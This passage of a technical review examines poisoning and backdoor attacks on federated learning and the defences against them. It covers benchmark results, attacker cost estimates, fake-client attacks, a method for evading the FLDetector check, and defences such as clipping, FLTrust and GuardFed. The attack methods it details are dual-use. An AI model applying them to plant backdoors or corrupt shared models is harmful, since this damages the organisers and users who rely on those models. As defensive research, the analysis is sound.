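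Multi-Krum was the best detector in BackFed. Against the fixed mark, 83% of the updates it removed were malicious, and the attack's success rate fell to 12.2%. But Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would have. They also state that Multi-Krum cut the success rate of edge-case backdoors to below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%.

The defences ranked differently against single-round attacks than against repeated ones, so an organiser who looked at only one type would pick the wrong defence for the other. When attackers scaled their updates to replace the model in one round, norm clipping and the trimmed mean reduced the success rate to below 1% on both datasets. Krum stopped this attack on FEMNIST but let it succeed 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, apparently because the scaled updates lay close to one another. Against attackers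 who returned round after round, Krum did much better and clipping did little, with the fixed mark still working 48.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 under clipping.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

The strongest attacks in BackFed are A3FL and IBA, which optimise the trigger against the current global model instead of using a fixed mark. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded 100% of the time under every detector, even though Multi-Krum found most of the malicious updates. When Multi-Krum faced IBA, 82% of its removals were correct. For Multi-Krum, then, Dao and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that such attacks reduce detection to near-random levels.

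A likely reason is that the optimised triggers already worked without poisoning. Elsewhere, the paper reports that they reached success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. To that extent they are adversarial examples, which NIST classifies as evasion. A server that removed every malicious update would still face that part of the attack. A benchmark that reports only the final success rate counts this part as a failure of the aggregation rule, so it should also report how often the trigger works on an unpoisoned model.

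### Errors in the original tests

While building a shared test bed, Dao and colleagues found several faults in other researchers' code. Most attack implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image, although in real use someone would add it to the original. The published code for A3FL allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and the attack became much weaker once the team corrected this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, implemented the DeepSight defence incorrectly, which made DeepSight look worse at finding malicious updates.

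They also report that *Neurotoxin* trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. This may have inflated its success rates, although the comparison with an ordinary backdoor could still hold if both backdoors had the same advantage.

Tests also suggest that Neurotoxin's durability depends on whether the malicious clients share data. The attack worked better when they all used one dataset than when each had its own. With different data, the clients pick different parameters in which to hide the backdoor, and together these overlap more with the parameters that honest clients keep updating.

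Xie and colleagues' finding that a split trigger is stronger than a single mark is the clearest case of a claim that failed to hold in a common test. Dao and colleagues found the split trigger weaker when they kept the number of altered pixels equal and let the server choose clients at random. It improved when they made the malicious clients take part together, as in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger therefore suits an attacker who can count on having several malicious clients in the same round.

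### Attackers who know the defence

Both benchmarks run previously published attacks, most of which predate some of the defences or target different ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that targets Krum, so when the server uses DnC or FLTrust, the attacker is still trying to fool Krum. In BackFed, the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. Some defences may therefore score well partly because the attackers had not prepared for them.

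An average over several attacks can hide the worst result, which the organiser needs to know because an attacker who knows the defence will choose whichever attack works best against it. Multi-Krum's average of 8.6% for planted errors on CIFAR-10 covers seven attacks. The average would be the same if each attack succeeded about 9% of the time or if one succeeded 60% of the time and the other six always failed. The main tables in FLPoison don't distinguish these cases.

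Tuning is uneven too. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defences that trained slowly on non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, they have no results for FoolsGold and only partial results for DeepSight, because the software failed with the settings used. A designer who knew either method well might have made it run. Attacks that needed tuning might also have worked better with more expert attention, and a real attacker has more reason to do that work than benchmark builders with 2,040 settings to test.

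## How exposed production systems are

In most of the attacks on robust aggregation described so far, the attacker controlled at least 10% of the clients, and in many 20% or more. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that most poisoning research does not describe production systems. They tested attacks with much smaller shares of clients and concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice". Two of the four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, so they knew deployed systems well but also had a stake in the answer.

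### The price of a share

"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that an attacker can control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. To poison models, an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their built-in protections, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and Android's own checks, and pay engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app or its training tasks changed. A team with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Someone inside the company that makes the app might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably take over the server as well.

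This reasoning makes a 25% share of Gboard implausible, but it doesn't establish the two limits. Those come from surveys and expert discussions, including a 2020 Google workshop, not from a count of compromised devices.

We also need to know how many clients there are to turn a percentage into a cost. The relevant count is the number of phones that train one model, which is far smaller than the number of installations. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Gboard's newest training system, which trained an English-language model on data from 11.8 million phones. The table shows what different shares would cost at $25 per phone.

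| Phones training the model | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| 11.8 million | $29,500 | $295,000 | $2.95 million |
| 100,000 | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Hiring engineers and avoiding detection would cost extra, and for a small attack this might exceed the cost of the phones. Still, a rival company could easily afford to control 1% of the clients of an app with 100,000 users, a share a hundred times the proposed limit for model poisoning.

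### Accuracy with few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three tasks with non-IID data. For FEMNIST, they split each of 3,400 people's handwriting into ten parts to make 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 per round for 500 rounds. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, had 5,000. In both of these tasks, the server picked 25 clients per round.

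The data poisoners pooled their examples, added noisy copies and gave them all false labels. The model poisoners trained to increase the loss on ordinary data, then scaled the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. Plain averaging puts no limit on an update's length, so against it they could multiply the update by a number as large as 10²⁰.

The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

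| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper reports inconsistent losses on FEMNIST. Its results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, but its introduction gives 2 and 10. It also describes the losses on the other two datasets as very low, despite a nine-point drop on Purchase. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning can't come from simply making some of the clients malicious, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

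Simple defences did much better. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, most losses stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients acting as model poisoners, there was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and a loss of less than five points with clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues favour clipping because it takes little computation. The server measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients.

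They also found that limiting how many examples a client may use works as a defence, but only against data poisoning. An honest FEMNIST client has about 20 examples and, with their settings, takes ten training steps per round. A malicious client with 20,000 examples takes 10,000 steps and can move its model much farther. The strongest data poisoning attacks relied on datasets of this size. The researchers consider 100 times the average dataset size a realistic maximum, because a phone has to finish training before the round ends. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the losses were negligible even at 1,000 times the average, under every aggregation rule including plain averaging, as long as no more than 1% of clients were malicious.

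### Whether "highly robust" is fair

To explain why untargeted attacks matter, Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of accuracy falling from 85% to between 78% and 82%, which they call significant for a production system. By that standard, a fall of 10 points on FEMNIST or 9 on Purchase is a serious failure, even though the attackers stayed within the proposed limits.

The damage under averaging is probably worse than reported, because the paper gives the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A single scaled update can wreck an averaged model, and the paper acknowledges that one such client "prevents any further learning". On FEMNIST, the server makes 25,000 client selections over 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients malicious, it picks an attacker 2.5 times on average, typically for the first time after about 200 rounds, and has only an 8% chance of never picking one. In most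 runs, the reported accuracy would therefore be the best the model reached before the attack, and the final model would be useless. An organiser who tested every version could return to the best one, but could not train it further without excluding the attacker or changing the aggregation rule.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of averaging to the many rounds in which the server picks no malicious client, but this explanation depends on each round having few clients. Gboard's rounds have 6,500, so if 0.01% of all clients were malicious, nearly half of the rounds would include at least one. Plain averaging would fail almost at once. With clipping, the same attackers would supply only 0.01% of the updates, and none of those updates could exceed the norm limit. The experiments are therefore good evidence for clipping but weak evidence for plain averaging.

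The study also covers only untargeted attacks. A backdoor needs far fewer clients. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 0.01% of clients were enough for an average success rate of 50% under averaging. Clipping makes this harder, and among the backdoors described earlier that got past it, *Neurotoxin*'s used the smallest share of malicious updates, about 0.2% of the total, in rounds of only ten clients. None of those experiments shows that 0.01% is enough against clipping in large rounds, but the results of Shejwalkar and colleagues don't rule this out, especially for rare inputs on which honest clients never correct the model.

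Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, support the view that research overstates the danger. They rebuilt well-known attacks for images, text and tables, using randomly selected clients and devices that differed in speed and connection quality. Several attacks that look strong under ideal conditions became unreliable or visibly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

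However, one of their illustrations overstates how unlikely a sustained attack is. They calculate that if the server picks 10% of clients each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening, but this is the chance that one particular client is picked five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of 100 clients has about a 67% chance of having at least one picked in any round, and a 13% chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds. Many attacks also work without consecutive rounds.

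### Fake clients

The cost estimates above assume that every client is a real phone. *MPAF* (2022), an attack that uses fake clients, avoids this cost by emulating phones in software. An attacker can run many emulated Android phones on one computer and fully control them. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already pointed out that when all clients have equal influence, enough fakes can outweigh any number of honest ones.

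Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake accounts out. They cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their conclusion depends on identity checks that they did not test.

Houmansadr, one of the four, later examined what happens without it. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the target app and real data, so a genuine client costs $100. In the paper's hybrid attack, the attacker hijacks a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to create convincing malicious updates for many fake clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10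 when the server combines updates by taking their median and attackers make up 20% of about 1,000 clients.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 genuine | 10.6% | $20,000 |
| 1 genuine, 249 fake | 13.3% | $250 |
| 251 fake | 32.8% | $251 |

The hybrid attack brought accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing, using data from one client that had no pictures for three of the ten classes. Clipping also failed at these shares of fakes. With 10% fakes, at a cost of $112, accuracy under a tight clipping limit was 52.5%. The same type of network reached 86.6% without an attack in the 2022 experiments, where the clients' data were somewhat less uneven.

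The prices are assumptions, and the simulated system is tiny. At $1 per fake client, gaining a 10% share of a system with a million honest phones would cost about $111,000. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients. They are more concerned about apps built on other companies' software, and about cameras and routers, which botnets often already control.

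### Banks and hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning by organisations' customers in cross-silo systems. In their example, 50 organisations train a model together, and 50 dishonest users each contribute 100 times the usual amount of data. These users either all send their data to one organisation or are spread one to each. The attacks had negligible effect even under plain averaging, because honest organisations outnumbered the affected one in the first case and honest users outnumbered the dishonest one within each organisation in the second.

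The researchers did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, and a bank that cheated would break its contract and risk prosecution. They add that ordinary data breaches are short and only steal information. These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but the tests with dishonest customers don't cover an organisation that corrupts its own records.

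*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulates both kinds of attack among hospitals, with an identity check that admits only verified participants. Without the check, three of the defences failed once fakes made up half of the participants. FoolsGold, which penalises clients that resemble one another, gave identical fakes no weight, even when they were a majority. But once each fake added its own random noise, the honest hospitals looked more alike than the fakes did, and FoolsGold penalised the honest hospitals instead. The identity check keeps fakes out but can't stop a genuine hospital that trains on inverted labels.

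### Safeguards in deployed systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues state that plain averaging is the only aggregation rule used in practice. That is no longer true of Gboard, whose language models now train with differential privacy. This requires the server to limit how much any one phone can change the model, normally by clipping the phone's update, and then add noise.

Many toolkits also offer clipping. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms from companies and universities and find stated protection against poisoning in only three. All three offer Krum, and two also offer Bulyan. But 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, and turning it on usually enables clipping too. The list covers the features available in the software, not those organisations have switched on, so it doesn't show how many live systems are unprotected.

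Differential privacy also gives a formal guarantee against poisoning, though a weak one. For the English-language model, Daly and colleagues set a privacy budget ρ of 0.232. By a standard inequality, the presence of k malicious phones can change the probability of any outcome, such as a working backdoor, by at most

k · √(ρ/2)

One phone can therefore change it by at most 34 percentage points, and two phones by at most 68. For three phones the bound exceeds 100, so there is no guarantee. Against a thousand phones, an organiser has to rely on the practical effect of clipping, for which the only evidence is experimental.

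Gboard's new system goes further by having phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google instead of computing updates themselves. Approved programs then do all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide their contents even from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running.

Google built this system for privacy, and Daly and colleagues measure its privacy and typing quality but not its resistance to poisoning. Still, the design should remove model poisoning by clients almost entirely. A hacked phone can upload invented text, but Google's program computes the gradients, so the attacker can't boost an update or disguise it among updates from other phones. Phones also upload their data before training starts, so an attacker can't adapt to the model as it develops. The remaining threat is data poisoning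 by someone who can't see the model, which the server's program could reduce by limiting how much text it uses from each phone.

The new system also removes the advantage an attacker could gain by keeping phones plugged in. When the old system trained a Japanese-language model for 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used them all equally.

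It also has drawbacks for defence. Google's staff can't read the uploads to check for poisoned text, and the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, which would hamper a later investigation. The approved training programs are public, so attackers can study any checks written into them. Daly and colleagues note that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

The proof of which program is running lets a phone check the server, but it doesn't show that the phone's data are genuine. The same limit applies to the federated agriculture system in *Private Computation Space* (2026), which verifies its cloud machines this way, and to the Google production system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), which collects statistics instead of training models. Intel's OpenFL can check clients too. It can run training inside protected hardware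 at each participant, and the server checks which code ran before it accepts an update. This is easier to require of ten hospitals than of millions of different phones, and it still doesn't detect false data.

Testing before release is another safeguard. Google compared the new English-language model with the existing one on 3.5 million phones per group, measuring typing speed and how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions. A model that had lost ten points of accuracy would probably have done visibly worse. But the test could miss a backdoor, or a loss of accuracy that the existing model shared.

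### The missing incident record

No confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a deployed federated system appears to be on the public record. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues promise examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. But their abstract names no incident and lists academic research as a possible source for each example.

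Poisoning attacks on production systems may be rare, since few organisations run large federated systems and criminals with access to thousands of phones can make more money in other ways. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of rarity, because a backdoor or a modest loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. A provider that discovered an attack might also retrain the model without telling anyone.

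If one attack in 20 were both discovered and made public, ten successful attacks would have a 60% chance of leaving no public trace. The lack of public reports is evidence against frequent, crude attacks that make a product stop working, since users would notice those, but it provides almost no evidence about backdoors.

### Training runs open to volunteers

Some projects let anyone with suitable hardware help train a model over the internet. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are of little use there, because they assume that other people's phones are hard to break into and that identity checks keep fakes out. In an open run, an attacker can just sign up. One attacker among 100 honest volunteers has a share of about 1%, and an attacker with 25 rented machines would have 20%, the level that Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic for phone apps.

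*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies poisoning in one such setting, decentralised reinforcement learning, where separate participants jointly improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good answers. According to the paper, a few of these systems exist for testing, but its authors knew of none that was active and paid participants. Payment would also give people a reason to submit fake work, even if they had no wish to harm the model.

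Open runs have one advantage over federated learning on private data. If the tasks and training data are public, the organiser can repeat some of the work and compare the results. If the organiser checks a random 5% of contributions, someone who cheats on 50 has about an 8% chance of escaping detection. Checking works only if honest machines produce results close enough to compare and a caught cheater can't sign up again under another name.

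## Why threat analyses rarely yield a complete defence

In federated learning on private data, the organiser can't check a client's work by repeating it, so it has to judge each client by its update, its past behaviour or the finished model. An attacker can prepare for each of these checks.

A complete defence would have to do at least six things:

1. Stop targeted attacks, backdoors and untargeted attacks.
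2. Hold up against an attacker who knows how it works.
3. Keep honest clients with unusual data in the training.
4. Cost little accuracy when nobody attacks.
5. Work without showing the server any single update.
6. Let the organiser undo an attack that comes to light later.

These requirements conflict. Removing unusual updates hinders attackers but also excludes honest clients with rare data. Hiding updates from the server protects privacy but rules out most of the checks described so far.

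The first requirement is also open-ended, because attackers can have other goals. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious clients that poison a model to find out whose data trained it. They train on a chosen record with a false label, which should raise the model's loss on that record. If the model keeps classifying the record correctly, an honest client probably holds it with the true label, and that client's training is counteracting the false one. In a group of hospitals, this could reveal that a particular person was a patient. The attack is meant to leave accuracy unchanged, so a defence could pass every test for the usual three goals and still miss it.

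### From the 2019 findings to a design

Each of Bhagoji and colleagues' findings suggests a requirement for a defence. The table pairs these requirements with mechanisms that later researchers have tried.

| Finding | Requirement | Candidate mechanism | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boosted update outweighed nine honest ones | Limit each client's effect on a round | Norm clipping | Small changes add up over many rounds, especially on rare inputs |
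| Krum adopted the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds | Don't let one update decide a round | Average every update that passes a filter | The filter needs a threshold or a number of attackers |
| The attacker trained its update to pass both checks | Use a check that is hard to rehearse | Compare updates with one from trusted data | The attacker may be able to estimate the trusted update |
| Too tight an accuracy margin would flag honest clients | Base thresholds on honest variation | Measure it on clients the organiser trusts | Trusted clients may not be typical |
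| The server needed individual updates for both checks | Check updates without seeing them | Cryptographic proofs | Affordable proofs cover fixed limits, not comparisons between clients |
| The model stayed accurate while mislabelling one sandal | Protect individual predictions | Certified voting among many models | Works only with few attackers and small groups |
| A thousand mislabelled copies of one picture had no effect | Preserve the dilution that averaging provides | Large rounds and a limit on examples per client | Many clients with poisoned data can still do damage |
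| Explanations of the poisoned model looked normal | Don't depend on inspecting the finished model | Keep records that allow retraining | Somebody still has to discover the attack |

The mechanisms are hard to combine. Certified voting trains many models, which multiplies the computation needed for any cryptographic proof. A filter that removes several updates per round leaves fewer honest updates to dilute any malicious ones it misses. Even pairing the median with an accuracy check would require clean test data and access to individual updates.

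### Why the shortfall persists

Threat analyses rarely yield a complete defence, partly because a single successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail. Bhagoji and colleagues needed only one malicious client and one picture to show that Krum and the median do not rule out targeted attacks. To show that a defence does rule them out, researchers would need evidence about every picture, every share of malicious clients and every way of dividing the data.

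Cryptographers face the same imbalance, but they can define exactly what counts as a forgery, and they have produced digital signatures that have withstood decades of attack. Federated learning has no equivalent definition of a malicious update, because when clients' data is non-IID, the same update could come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual examples. The lack of a definition probably does more than the imbalance to keep defences incomplete, and studying more attacks won't supply one.

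Many defences also require organisers to know how many clients are malicious, which they do not. Krum and the trimmed mean both take this number as an input. Even an organiser who knew the overall share would not know the number in each round. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. The average round contains two malicious clients, but about 32% of rounds contain three or more, which violates the assumptions of a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. Dropping four at each end would reduce the share of rounds that violate its assumptions to about 2.5%, but would leave only two of the ten values to average.

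Researchers may also gain more from publishing a new attack than from assembling a dull but reliable defence. This is a conjecture, since none of the studies discussed here measures it. Chen and colleagues say most published defences don't reach products because they are complicated to implement, need a lot of computation and require extra infrastructure, but their survey of platforms doesn't test these explanations.

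### Convenient tests

Weak testing can make an incomplete defence look complete. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences. They built on a 2023 paper by Khan and others, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, and identified six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
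| Relying on MNIST, an easy dataset | About 30% |
| Using IID data | About 50% |
| Training with FedSGD, which converges slowly | About 40% |
| No test in a cross-device setting | 76% |
| Using simple attacks, such as random noise | About 40% |
| No separate results for individual clients | 96% |

The choice of dataset alone can change whether a defence appears robust. With 20% of clients malicious, Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than one point on MNIST under Federated Averaging, but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Researchers who tested only MNIST could have attributed the small loss to the trimmed mean rather than to the dataset.

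"Non-IID" can also describe very different tests. Khan and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST among clients in two ways. The first, from Fang and colleagues, groups clients with similar data. The second uses a Dirichlet distribution, so that clients differ in both their classes and the amount of data they hold. At the most uneven setting of each, one attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84% to 75% with the first method and from 86% to 59% with the second. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 51% with the second method.

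Testing with FedSGD or with few clients makes the attack look more harmful, so a defence appears more necessary than it may be. Under FedSGD, the attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81%. Under Federated Averaging, which needed only 50 rounds, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. On posts by about 342,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, according to one passage in the paper, or fewer than 2%, according to another.

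Khan and colleagues also attacked FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose behaviour is inconsistent over time. For client k in round t, the server predicts

predicted update = last update + H · (change in the global model)

where H estimates the curvature of the loss, and so how the update should respond to the change in the model. The server adds up each client's prediction errors over several rounds and splits the clients into groups. It treats the group with the largest errors as malicious, removes it and restarts training.

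The attacker can calculate the same prediction. It sends the predicted update plus a harmful change about as large as the average prediction error for an honest client. If that error is 0.3, the attacker moves its update by 0.3. The next prediction starts from the update the attacker has just sent, so the attacker could move by another 0.3 in the next round without looking less consistent. At least some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset, algorithm and share of attackers. However, the tests generally made the strong assumption that the attacker knew the honest clients' updates.

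On FEMNIST, the detector failed even without this attack, flagging no clients, honest or malicious. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of honest updates when each client holds one person's handwriting.

Only 4% of the papers in the review report results for individual clients. A model can perform poorly for a few honest clients with unusual data with almost no effect on its overall accuracy, so there is little evidence on whether most defences harm these clients.

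### Checking updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation typically hides updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose an honest client wants to send 0.2 and an attacker −10. They agree on a random number, say 57, which the first client adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 57.2 and −67. Neither number reveals the original update, but their sum is still −9.8. In a real system, each client shares such numbers with several others.

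If clients mask their updates so that the server sees only the sum, the server can compute a plain average but cannot apply the robust aggregation rules. The server could have the clients' software clip updates before masking them, but an attacker who controls the software would skip that step.

Three platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues offer a robust rule. Only two of them, IBM FL and Flower, also list secure aggregation, and an organiser may not be able to use both features together. More than half of the industrial platforms don't list secure aggregation, so the conflict between the two features doesn't affect every system. Without secure aggregation, an organiser can inspect updates, but clients have to trust the server with information that may reveal something about their data.

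Two systems, RoFL and EIFFeL, partly resolve the conflict by making each client prove that its hidden update is acceptable. In RoFL, the client sends a cryptographic commitment to each parameter of its update, which fixes the parameter's value without revealing it. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed values stay within a length limit and reveals nothing else about them. Commitments can be added together, so the server can check that they match the sum from secure aggregation. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker in the example could no longer send −10.

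The overhead grows with the size of the model. A commitment on a commonly used elliptic curve takes 32 bytes, while an ordinary parameter takes four. For the 1,663,370-parameter network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the commitments would take about 53 megabytes per client per round, compared with 6.7 for the update itself. The proofs add to this, and both sides spend time computing or checking them.

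EIFFeL splits each update into pieces that are meaningless on their own and distributes them among the other clients. The clients and the server then jointly run a public check, such as a limit on the update's norm, and leave out updates that fail. This allows more kinds of checks than RoFL's norm limits. But each piece contains as many numbers as the full update, so with 100 clients and the same model, a client would have to send about 660 megabytes per round even at four bytes per number. EIFFeL reports 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients for a much smaller MNIST model.

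If clients prove that their updates are short, a server can combine norm clipping with secure aggregation. But a short update can still be harmful, and clipping remains weak against attackers who take part in many rounds to cause errors on rare inputs. Krum, the median and clustering are much harder to combine with secure aggregation because they compare clients' updates with one another. Protected hardware like Gboard's is another option, because a program running there could inspect individual updates without showing them to Google's staff.

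### Defences from attack researchers

Some researchers who study attacks do propose defences. After attacking robust rules, Fang and colleagues developed two defences that use clean validation data. As Khan and colleagues describe them, the server measures how including each update affects the combined model. One method rejects the updates that most increase the error rate, and the other rejects those that most increase the loss. Fang and colleagues found that these defences worked against their attack only in some settings. One mislabelled sandal among thousands of validation pictures would barely change either measure.

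Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed DnC in the same 2021 paper as the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. For each update δᵢ, the server computes

sᵢ = ((δᵢ − μ) · v)²

where μ is the average update and v, a vector of length 1, is the direction in which the updates vary most. The server removes the updates with the highest scores. It can repeat the process with new random samples of the parameters and keep only the updates that pass every time.

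DnC addresses a weakness of distance checks. In the earlier example, all 100 updates are equally far from the honest average, although the 20 attackers share a direction. Along the attackers' direction, 20 updates are at 1 and the rest are near 0, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Along one honest client's direction, only that client's update is at 1, so the variance is about 0.01. The variance is therefore about 16 times larger along the attackers' direction.

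The same calculation shows where DnC fails. A lone attacker produces a variance of about 0.01, just like an honest client. Updates from twenty hospitals with the same unusual scanner could share a direction and look like those from the 20 attackers. DnC also needs an estimate of the number of attackers to decide how many updates to remove. In the FLPoison benchmark, it preserved accuracy fairly well but let more than half of the planted errors through on MNIST.

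### Systems that combine several checks

No single filter covers every kind of attack, so designers have combined several. In FLAME, which was built mainly against backdoors, grouping is meant to remove updates that point in an unusual direction, clipping limits boosted updates, and added noise should remove what remains of a backdoor. The group it keeps must contain more than half of the clients.

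These steps still depend on honest clients' updates pointing in similar directions. When data is uneven across clients, the main group may exclude honest clients and include an attacker whose update is close to the average. In the BackFed benchmark, a simple backdoor succeeded more often under FLAME than under plain averaging.

FLTrust gives the server its own reference instead of relying on a majority. The server trains on a small clean dataset in each round to produce an update δ₀. It then gives each client a trust score

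Tᵢ = max(0, cos(δᵢ, δ₀))

The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The server rescales every client's update to the length of δ₀, then averages the updates, weighted by trust score. Suppose δ₀ is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), and an attacker sends (6, 8). Their cosines with δ₀ give the honest client a score of 0.8 and the attacker 0.6. Rescaling cuts the attacker's update to (0.6, 0.8), so boosting no longer helps. But the attacker still gets a weight of 0.6 and pushes the model partly at right angles to δ₀. An update of (−10, 0) would get no weight, because its cosine with δ₀ is −1.

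FLTrust's designers reported that, with a clean server dataset of fewer than 100 examples, it withstood adaptive attacks by 40% to 60% of clients. Later tests by EnCAgg's designers, described below, gave much less favourable results. The clean data must also resemble the clients' data. If the server's examples include no pictures from one hospital's scanner, an honest update from that hospital may get a low score.

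### GuardFed and fairness

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to an attacker who wants the model to be unfair as well as inaccurate. To make it unfair, malicious clients swap a sensitive attribute in their data, such as a person's recorded sex. To make it inaccurate, they send updates that point away from the honest direction, a method based on *Fall of Empires*. Every malicious client can do both, or they can split into two groups that do one each.

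The server starts with 1% of the original training data and generates synthetic records equal to another 4%, preserving the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. It trains a reference model on these records, weighted so that the sensitive attribute doesn't predict the answer. Each client then gets the score

Tᵢ = max(0, cos(δᵢ, δ₀)) · e^(−τFᵢ)

Fᵢ measures unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of actual positive cases that the client's model identifies. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold. With a cosine of 0.8 and τ set to 10, a client with an Fᵢ of 0.05 scores 0.49, while one with an Fᵢ of 0.3 scores 0.04.

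Li and colleagues tested the system on census records and on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. The server picked 20 of 100 clients per round, and 20% were malicious. The table gives results on COMPAS when the data are IID and different groups of attackers do the two jobs. FairGuard is an earlier defence against unfairness.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked |
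|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.6% | 55.5% | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| Median | 65.8% | 65.7% | 0.127 | 0.211 |
| FLTrust | 64.5% | 63.4% | 0.103 | 0.197 |
| FLTrust with FairGuard | 64.2% | 63.7% | 0.169 | 0.194 |
| GuardFed | 65.9% | 65.8% | 0.044 | 0.048 |

The small fairness gap for plain averaging under attack is misleading, because a model that guesses treats both groups alike. GuardFed and the median both preserved accuracy, but GuardFed was fairer, and much of that advantage was present even without an attack.

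On the census data with IID clients and no attack, combining two existing defences, FairGuard and FLTrust, left a larger gap than using either alone. The gap was 0.003 with FairGuard, 0.274 with FLTrust and 0.313 with both. An organiser therefore can't assume that adding a second defence will preserve the first one's benefits.

GuardFed's tests also don't show whether it can resist an attacker who prepares for it, because Li and colleagues report no attack designed to pass both parts of the trust score. *Fall of Empires* is easy to stop for any defence that uses this cosine, since an update opposite to the honest direction gets a trust score of zero. Li and colleagues also describe a Dirichlet setting of 5 as highly non-IID, whereas Khan and colleagues used settings from 0.1 to 0.5, which make clients' data differ far more.

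The balance between accuracy and fairness also needs care, because the model broke down under the divided attack when τ was 50. At that setting, even a client with a gap of only 0.05 and a cosine of 0.8 scores less than 0.07, so the threshold may exclude most honest clients. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only tabular data and binary sensitive attributes.

### Validation by clients, and clients the server trusts

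A server without clean data can ask clients to check updates. In FLShield, the server builds candidate models from the updates and sends them to clients acting as validators, which test them on their own data and report how the loss changes for each class. The server uses these reports to decide which updates to keep. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang and colleagues describe FLShield as combining validation accuracy with cosine similarity.

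Validation by clients draws on more varied data than a server is likely to have, but malicious clients can lie in their reports. Honest validators can test a candidate model only on the data they hold, so if none has an image of a Southwest Airlines plane, none will notice that the model labels such planes as trucks. The papers on GuardFed and EnCAgg don't include FLShield in their comparisons, so they offer no independent evidence of how well it works.

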